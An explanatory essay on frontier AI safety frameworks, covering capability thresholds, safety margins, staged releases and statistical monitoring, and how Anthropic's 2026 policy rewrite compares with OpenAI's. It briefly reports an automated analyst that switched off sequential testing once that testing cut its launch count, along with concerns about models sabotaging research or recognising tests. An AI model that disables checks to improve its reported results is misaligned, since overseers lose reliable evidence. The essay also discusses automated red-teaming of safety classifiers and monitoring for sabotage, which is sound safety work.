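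| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, although cyber ability was the main reason the company restricted access to its first Mythos model. A developer can act on a danger without having a threshold for it, but outsiders then have no published standard for judging the decision.

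The three companies also set their thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only that the pace of progress double, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. A company whose progress had tripled in speed because of AI could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's.

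Developers' policies are least consistent on internal use. A model that writes its developer's code, or helps train its own successor, can do harm before any customer has seen it. Anthropic's 30-day promise starts only after staff are using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal use, but the company's policy sets no test that a model must pass first. OpenAI has recently gone further than its written framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate controls for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one to the next.

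OpenAI's framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. When OpenAI later rated Astra Critical, it still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the April 2025 version.

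In all three companies, the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to release it.

### How far below the danger to set the trigger

Suppose that harm begins when a model's true ability reaches 100 on some scale. Tests may understate ability by 15%, because evaluators haven't found the best prompts or tools. Ability may also grow by 20% before the next test, as users and developers improve the tools around the model or training continues. To stay below 100 until the next test, true ability today can be at most 100 ÷ 1.2, or about 83. A test that understates by 15% would show this as 0.85 × 83, or about 71. In general,

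trigger = H × (1 − u) ÷ (1 + g)

where H is the score at which harm begins, u is the share by which tests may understate ability, and g is the growth that may occur before the next test. Both corrections matter, as other values show:

| Tests understate ability by | No growth before next test | 20% growth | 44% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 83 | 69 |
| 15% | 85 | 71 | 59 |
| 30% | 70 | 58 | 49 |

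In the last column, growth of 20% occurs twice between tests, either because the developer tests half as often or because progress is twice as fast. In October 2024, Anthropic moved from assessments every three months to every six because it had found that the shorter interval pushed staff to run evaluations frequently instead of improving them. That is a fair reason, but in this example even a perfect test every six months needs a lower trigger (69) than the flawed test every three months (71).

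With a low trigger, the model will refuse some customers' legitimate questions about biology. If the tests turn out to be accurate and the model doesn't improve, those refusals won't make anyone safer.

Companies have tried to build such margins. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its tests, meant to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In its first policy, Anthropic promised a margin in terms of *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

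Anthropic could not keep this promise. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In the next version of the policy, Anthropic dropped the figure and called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

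A sixfold buffer might also have been too small. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues examined techniques such as better prompting and giving models tools. Most improved performance on the relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. If someone discovered one such technique after a model was tested, it could use up most of the buffer.

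The formula is most useful for showing what a developer would need to know. Evaluators can help estimate u by retesting an old model with new methods to see how much they missed. Trends across models can help estimate g. Nobody has measured H for any catastrophic harm, and an error in H changes the trigger by the same proportion. If harm begins at 80 instead of 100, the trigger falls from 71 to 57.

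### When the tests stopped giving clear answers

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not used before. It had ruled out that any earlier model was over the threshold for weapons, but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model was over the threshold. In one trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans written without it. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

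A simple rule shows why precaution was the right choice here and why it may be harder to repeat. If safeguards cost C and would prevent an expected loss of L from a model that is over the threshold, they are worth having when the probability of being over it is greater than C ÷ L. With C = 1 and L = 100, any probability above 1% is enough. With C = 50, the probability must be above 50%, so doubt about whether the model is over the threshold can decide whether the safeguards are worth having. In the post explaining its later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but it did not expect the same of higher levels.

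More testing did not settle how much biological risk Anthropic's models pose. According to the company, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

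Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a case that it had identified and reduced the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. But it acknowledged that, for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The evidence for Opus 4.6 included a survey of 16 employees.

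Anthropic responded by doing much of what the threshold would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful result, since the report was useful whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. According to ai.rud.is, by August the company's best task-based tests of research ability had *saturated*, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could not distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. In terms of the formula, a test cannot set off the trigger if its highest possible score is below the trigger value.

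### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced much of the if-then structure. The Centre for the Governance of AI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits this general commitment.

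Anthropic gave three reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too uncertain to make a strong public case. Governments had moved slowly, and policy in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called it "currently not possible" to achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights.

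These reasons are based on Anthropic's argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company added that this had not yet happened.

In place of its earlier promises, the policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely at the highest capability levels. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider, including users backed by a leading state and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests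 of its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and published reports on all of these. It says that it can't guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy. One goal from February was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

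The third element is a *risk report* every three to six months, which covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Its section on sabotage rests on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is small. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can dispute each claim, but would find it hard to dispute a bare statement that a model is below a threshold.

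Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by telling *Time* that it would not have helped anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors went ahead. A promise that a company expects to break is also worse than no promise, because other people plan around it. Anthropic could have kept the policy's old form by defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. The current version also adds some measures, such as requiring outside experts to publicly review the company's reasoning in certain cases.

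The first such reviews were critical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report of February 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Defenders can take that as a sign that the reviewers are independent, and critics as a sign that the reports are weak.

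Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some had presumably chosen to work for or support the company partly because of its commitment to pause. He also describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, which leaves outsiders few commitments to hold the company to. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

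Anthropic's reasons support some parts of the rewrite better than others. The argument about rivals is a reason not to promise a unilateral stop, but it doesn't justify giving up fixed triggers for less drastic responses, such as a longer holding period, a smaller first group of users or an outside review. Because the tests are ambiguous, triggers should be set lower, as the formula does, and Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 showed that a company can act on a threshold without being sure the model has crossed it. Anthropic kept a few fixed triggers for less drastic responses but could have kept more. One that it kept requires an outside review when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information.

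### The clauses on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Separately, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily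 delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival has poor safeguards, which is the case that worries most people. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because one secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four relevant competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of convincing Anthropic with its case for safety, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

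OpenAI also has a clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders can check this clause more easily than Anthropic's, because the trigger is a public release and OpenAI has to say when it has used the clause.

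Anthropic has one procedural protection against overuse of the argument that others would do it anyway. If a comparison with rivals' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Trust appoints some of the board's members and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

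### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for automated research was the first major test of the new policy. A company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress in AI speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation.

"Dramatic" here means doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. The company compares the current rate with both the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much to research and the rate it would now expect without AI's help.

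Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. The July revision dealt with a case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

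The measurements then came very close to the threshold. In the August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

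METR also studied the following months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as roughly double the earlier rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, concluded in a personal capacity that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's range is too wide to show whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2.2.

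In a 10 November filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. The word "expect" serves the same purpose as g in the formula for a safety margin. Without it, the company would have to wait for finished models to confirm a trend, and by then, as Zinner points out, the research that a safety decision should govern has already happened.

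Cotra's analysis gives another reason to act early. Progress depends on computing power as well as research staff, so staff must work much more than twice as fast before overall progress doubles. In Cotra's rough model, the required speed-up was 4 to 9 times at first and is perhaps 10 times by now, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff had informally reported. A threshold on overall progress therefore lags behind automation. A threshold on the speed of researchers' work would have given an earlier warning, though staff may misjudge their own speed.

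Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic meant or when it expected them.

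Meeting the threshold triggered the company's plans for security, logging and testing, but did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications. Then, on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's plan for this threshold contains no such pause. Supporters of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic paused without a general promise to do so, while critics can reply that it is equally free to resume.

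### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they assess whether a model has reached those thresholds, and which safeguards they apply as a result. They must also review these assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

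California's SB 53 leaves the choice of thresholds to the company. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. This makes published promises more reliable, but it also encourages vague ones, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to respond "appropriately". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A threshold based on OpenAI's definition could therefore miss an attack that easily meets SB 53's.

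The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to define risk tiers, normally based on what a model can do, for each of four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so that the developer always has another threshold to watch for. The developer must also explain which safeguards each tier requires, and should go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

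The code also calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people may get around. The first two correspond to g and u in the formula above, but the code doesn't give values for them. Developers may use other criteria instead of tiers if they can justify them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

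Companies increasingly keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how it meets the Californian and European rules. It still bases its own decisions, including practices that go beyond the law, on its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the legal document covers models it has released and, only "in some cases", models in internal use. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Finding out which thresholds a company has to respect therefore requires reading both documents, and the one with the more ambitious promises may be easier to change.

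OpenAI is also moving from fixed levels towards written arguments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The paper treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a distant goal. The proposal would move the decision to before any release, which matters if a model could do harm during training.

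### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from criteria on which no company did well. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and measure what the companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do.

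METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes the frameworks look more alike. Most had capability thresholds, plans to protect model weights, safeguards for released models and conditions for halting deployment. The two findings are compatible because METR described which elements the policies contained, while Stelling and colleagues graded how well the companies had developed them.

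Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specify a capability level at which they would pause development. Until a company decides how much risk is too much, it can't say at what score harm begins, so it can't know how much safety margin a trigger score such as 71 leaves.

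## Deciding how long to watch a stage and how many users it needs

Triggers are useful only if a stage has enough users, and lasts long enough, for harm to show up in the figures. Many stages of a careful release will have no serious incidents, so a developer needs to know how much evidence of safety their absence provides.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each use of a model has the same small probability p of causing an incident, independently of every other use. The chance of seeing no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

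(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n uses with no incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no incidents in n uses would be less than 5%.

A pilot with 20,000 sessions and no incidents therefore has an upper bound of 1.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions. If full release means 100 million sessions a day, that rate would produce 15,000 incidents a day. The true number may be zero, but 20,000 sessions are too few to show it.

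Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it kills fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 20 million by then. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles.

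A pilot can also record no incidents because monitoring missed them. If monitoring catches a share d of incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate rises to 3/(d·n). With d = 0.2, the 20,000-session pilot is compatible with up to 75,000 incidents a day.

The formula still works after an incident, but the 3 becomes about 4.7 after one detected incident, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

### From a clean record to the next step

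The rule also limits how large the next stage can be. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most H expected incidents in a stage of N uses. At the highest rate compatible with the record, the stage would have N × 3/n incidents, so

N ≤ H·n ÷ 3

or H·d·n ÷ 3 if monitoring misses some incidents. After 20,000 clean sessions, a developer that can tolerate 30 minor incidents may allow 200,000 sessions in the next stage. If those are clean too, the record grows to 220,000 sessions and the following stage may have 2.2 million.

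The number of stages depends heavily on H. Starting from 20,000 clean sessions, with every later stage also clean and monitoring perfect, the developer needs the following number of stages before it can allow a full day of 100 million sessions:

| Expected incidents tolerated per stage (H) | Growth in the record per stage | Stages needed before full release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | elevenfold | 3 |
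| 3 | double | 13 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 114 |

Even H = 0.001 may be too high for a catastrophe, and meeting it for a single day of full release would require a clean record of 300 billion sessions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that showing very low failure rates may take an infeasible amount of failure-free driving. Engineers can reduce the driving needed by counting other evidence, such as experience with earlier, similar systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which starts from such evidence and extends a fleet's use in stages as safe driving accumulates. The reliability of the result then depends on the quality of that initial evidence.

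### When the record does not carry over

The limit on N assumes that the next stage has the same kinds of users as the last, that they behave the same way, and that incidents are independent.

Evidence from different conditions is worth much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new setting. The engineers start 80% confident that the car is safe enough there, and 200 clean test scenarios there raise this to 84.4%. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raise it only to about 89.9%, where it levels off, even though the new setting has fewer hazardous situations.

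Sessions are also rarely independent, because the same people come back. If 2,000 people account for the 20,000 sessions, and each person's habits either always or never lead to an incident, the pilot provides in effect only 2,000 independent observations, and the upper bound is ten times higher.

Attackers can break all three assumptions. They can stay away or behave well until access is wide, and they share what they find. Suppose one session in 10 million reveals a way around the filters. The pilot has a 0.2% chance of including such a session. At full release there are about ten such sessions a day, and each discoverer can pass the method on to thousands of people. We can't learn much about this risk from the early stages, whatever the value of n.

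A developer can learn more from ordinary sessions by estimating how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so a test of 20,000 queries could support a forecast for 20 million. The forecast still assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones, so it doesn't solve the problem of attackers who stay away.

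### Why repeated looks mislead

Many harms occur at some rate even without the new release. Every version of an app crashes sometimes, for example, so the developer has to compare the new version's crash rate with the old version's. If the developer checks the results once, a standard statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless releases. Checking repeatedly raises that rate, because each check can produce an alarming result by chance. If the developer checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first alarming result, the test gives a false alarm for about 14% of harmless releases, and with ten checks about 19%. Similarly, checking repeatedly and advancing at the first reassuring result lets too many harmful releases through.

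Clean records are an exception. A record that is clean today was also clean at every earlier look, so checking it daily doesn't weaken the rule of three.

**Wald's sequential test.** In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a look after every observation. The developer chooses an acceptable incident rate and an unacceptable one, say 1 and 3 per 10,000 sessions. After each session it calculates Λ, which is how many times more probable the record would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. It then follows this rule:

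- stop and raise the alarm if Λ ≥ (1 − β) ÷ α
- stop and advance if Λ ≤ β ÷ (1 − α)
- otherwise keep watching

Here α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a harmful release. If both are 5%, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. Each incident triples Λ, and each clean session lowers it by about 0.02%. Three incidents in the first 1,750 sessions trigger an alarm. With no incidents, the developer can advance after about 14,700 sessions, and each incident adds about 5,500 sessions to the wait.

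**Group-sequential limits.** Drug researchers usually plan a few looks in advance and divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among them. With five looks, Pocock's method raises the alarm at any look where the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) is below about 0.016. The O'Brien–Fleming limit is about 0.000005 at the first look and rises to about 0.041 at the last. Pocock's limits usually suit a release better because they make it easier to stop a harmful change early.

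People under pressure to launch may dislike such limits, and automated systems may also abandon them. In simulations for *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), the system developing the launch rules turned on sequential testing, then turned it off when its performance report showed far fewer launches. With results still checked daily, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5%. The system also wrote a rule that required a p-value below 0.0004 on days 4 to 13 and below 0.0414 on day 14. Together, these thresholds allow at most a 4.5% chance of a false alarm on any one measure.

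**Anytime-valid methods** need no schedule for checking the data. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the release is harmful, at odds that are fair if it is harmless. If the release is harmless, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A developer that tracks this imaginary bet and raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often it checks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that researchers can look at the data at arbitrary times without changing the threshold.

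Continuous monitoring requires more data in the worst case. An approximation published by Uber's engineers implies that a continuously monitored test needs about 60% more data than a single planned test to have a 90% chance of detecting a given effect. On average, though, it detects the effect with about a quarter less data, because large differences show up early.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data can violate. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a set of anytime-valid alarms went off in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tested. The harm in that study came from responding automatically to the alarms, and the study found no existing method that bounds the harm from a wrong alarm.

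### How software firms choose their stages

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's method for balancing speed, quality and risk. At the time, LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year. Staff had been taking about four steps to reach all users, with roughly six days at each, and had used more than 300 different sequences of percentages in one year.

Xu and colleagues showed that running a small stage for longer is often a mistake. Testing on 10% of users for one week gives a more precise result than testing on 5% for two weeks, partly because many of the second week's users are the same people. A change that cuts revenue by 1% can go unnoticed for two weeks at 10% of users, which loses more money than testing it on 50% for two days, long enough to detect the drop.

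The method defines the risk of a step as the relative change in a measure, multiplied by the share of users the feature affects and the share of traffic in the next stage. The people responsible for each measure decide how much risk is tolerable. Each day, a sequential test classifies the next step as tolerable, too risky, or undecided for lack of evidence. If it is still undecided after seven days, the system recommends going ahead. Once a feature reaches 50% of users, where the comparison is most precise, it stays there for at least a week to cover weekdays and weekends.

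LinkedIn tracks over a hundred measures for most experiments. If each were tested at the 5% significance level, a harmless change would set off about five false alarms per hundred measures, so the method requires stronger evidence from each one.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 484 past experiments. At 5% of users, the method would have advanced 58% of the experiments after one day, and data from the full week supported all of these decisions. 71% of the experiments would have reached the 50% stage, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. However, the sample included only experiments that had spent at least a week at 50%, which probably left out the worst failures.

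LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of treating a risky step as tolerable, because it can identify bad experiments quickly. It accepts only a 1% chance of treating a tolerable step as risky. For a dangerous ability in an AI model, a developer should be more careful to avoid the first error than the second. If it still can't tell after seven days whether the step is tolerable, it should wait longer.

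Uber combined hourly sequential tests with different ways of choosing the next stage. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) compares fixed daily percentages with two adaptive methods. One picks a stage large enough to detect a difference of a given size. The other picks the largest stage that keeps the chance of exceeding a loss limit below 10%, which is similar to the limit H·n/3 but also works when incidents have occurred.

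They ran each method 200 times on a week of real data with no fault in it, and 200 times after adding an artificial fault that changed the measure by 5% on average:

| How Uber chose the next stage | Average hours to detect the fault | Average hours to full release without a fault | Faulty releases that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1, 5, 20, 50% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed: 1, 10, 20, 50% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
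| Size needed to detect a difference | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Loss limit | 44 | 52 | 12% |

All four methods detected at least 97% of the faults and gave false alarms in at most 1.5% of harmless releases. The loss-limit method was the fastest, but the slower fixed schedule exceeded the limit no more often. Zhao and colleagues recommend that companies start with a fixed schedule because it is simple and transparent. They also had to correct for the similarity between one person's sessions, because without the correction the sequential test gave too many false alarms.

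Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, set one harm budget for a whole release instead of a limit for each stage. After each stage, their algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and calculates the largest next stage that is unlikely to exhaust it. In 5,000 simulations that allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, the actual chance was about 1.2%. Saving part of the budget for later stages sped up the release of a feature that began badly and then improved. But the algorithm failed to control the risk when the feature's effect kept worsening from stage to stage, because it used earlier stages to assess each new one. A model whose users gradually learn to misuse it would have this kind of worsening effect.

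Later work has tried to adapt the method to abuse and changing conditions. *Counterfactual Invariant Envelopes for Financial UX* (2026) proposes a controller for financial features in a streaming service that adjusts exposure as signs of abuse appear and the risk budget runs down. Abuse rates are noisy when few people have a feature, so the controller also uses estimates from a comparison group. The paper evaluates it only in simulations. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) covers replacing a machine-learning model because conditions have changed. The new model may have learned from corrupted data, and conditions keep changing during the comparison, so the framework treats the comparison length and rollback margin as variables to test by experiment.

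### Setting the holding period from the detection lag

None of these tests can count harm that has not appeared yet. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, simulated a product change that made purchases arrive sooner but lowered their total value. Early results favoured the change, but the old version eventually did better. Similarly, a new version in a staged release can look safer at first because its harms take longer to appear.

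Lindon and Kallus also applied their method to a real software release. Half of the devices ran the new version, which caused some to run out of memory after minutes or hours. The method estimated how many devices would have crashed so far if all had been running the new version, but not how many would crash later. It revealed the problem almost immediately.

A holding period has to cover three things:

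holding period = time to gather n uses + detection lag + time to analyse the data

For a large service, the number of uses needed rarely determines how long a stage must last. A stage that receives 1% of 100 million daily sessions gathers 20,000 sessions in 29 minutes. The other two terms account for most of the five weeks between steps in England's roadmap.

In practice, the lag varies between incidents. Suppose half of the incidents show up within 10 days of the use that caused them, half of the rest in the next 10 days, and so on. If all the uses take place on the first day of a 14-day stage, about 62% of incidents will be visible by the end. If the uses are spread evenly over the 14 days, only 36% will be, because the latest uses have had little time to cause visible harm. With d = 0.36 in the rule of three, 20,000 clean sessions count as about 7,200, which raises the upper bound from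 1.5 to 4.2 incidents per 10,000 sessions.

Admitting everyone on the first day therefore gives more information, but it exposes everyone before the first warning, as in the TGN1412 trial. A developer can first admit a few sentinels to check for immediate harm, then admit the rest of the group together and wait. It has to wait 33 days after any given day to see 90% of that day's incidents.

The arithmetic is much less favourable for slow misuse. If half of the incidents appeared within six months, a developer would see 5% of them after 14 days, 20% after 60 days and 29% after 90. Seeing 90% would take about 20 months, and newer models would have replaced the one on trial by then.

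### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

When Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in releases, he also called for legal speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it internally to improve the abilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes these terms and supports the idea, but wants a longer wait.

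Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models' abilities.

Amodei compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's "control rod", so its main purpose is to limit speed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects the 60-day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the 14-day wait to delay it by two weeks. Both estimates come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so their broad agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. Häggström (2026),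 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate.

The need to monitor more tasks is not a good reason for a longer wait, because a company can run more copies of the model at once instead. Suppose staff give the new model 50,000 monitored tasks in 14 days, none of them research on future models. They find no sabotage, and their monitoring would catch half of any that occurred. The upper bound on the sabotage rate is then 12 tasks per 100,000. If they continued at the same pace and still found none, it would be about 2.8 after 60 days and 1.9 after 90. If the company later gave the model a million research tasks a month, these bounds would allow 120, 28 and 19 sabotaged tasks a month. With enough copies running at once, the company could reach the 60-day or 90-day bound within 14 days.

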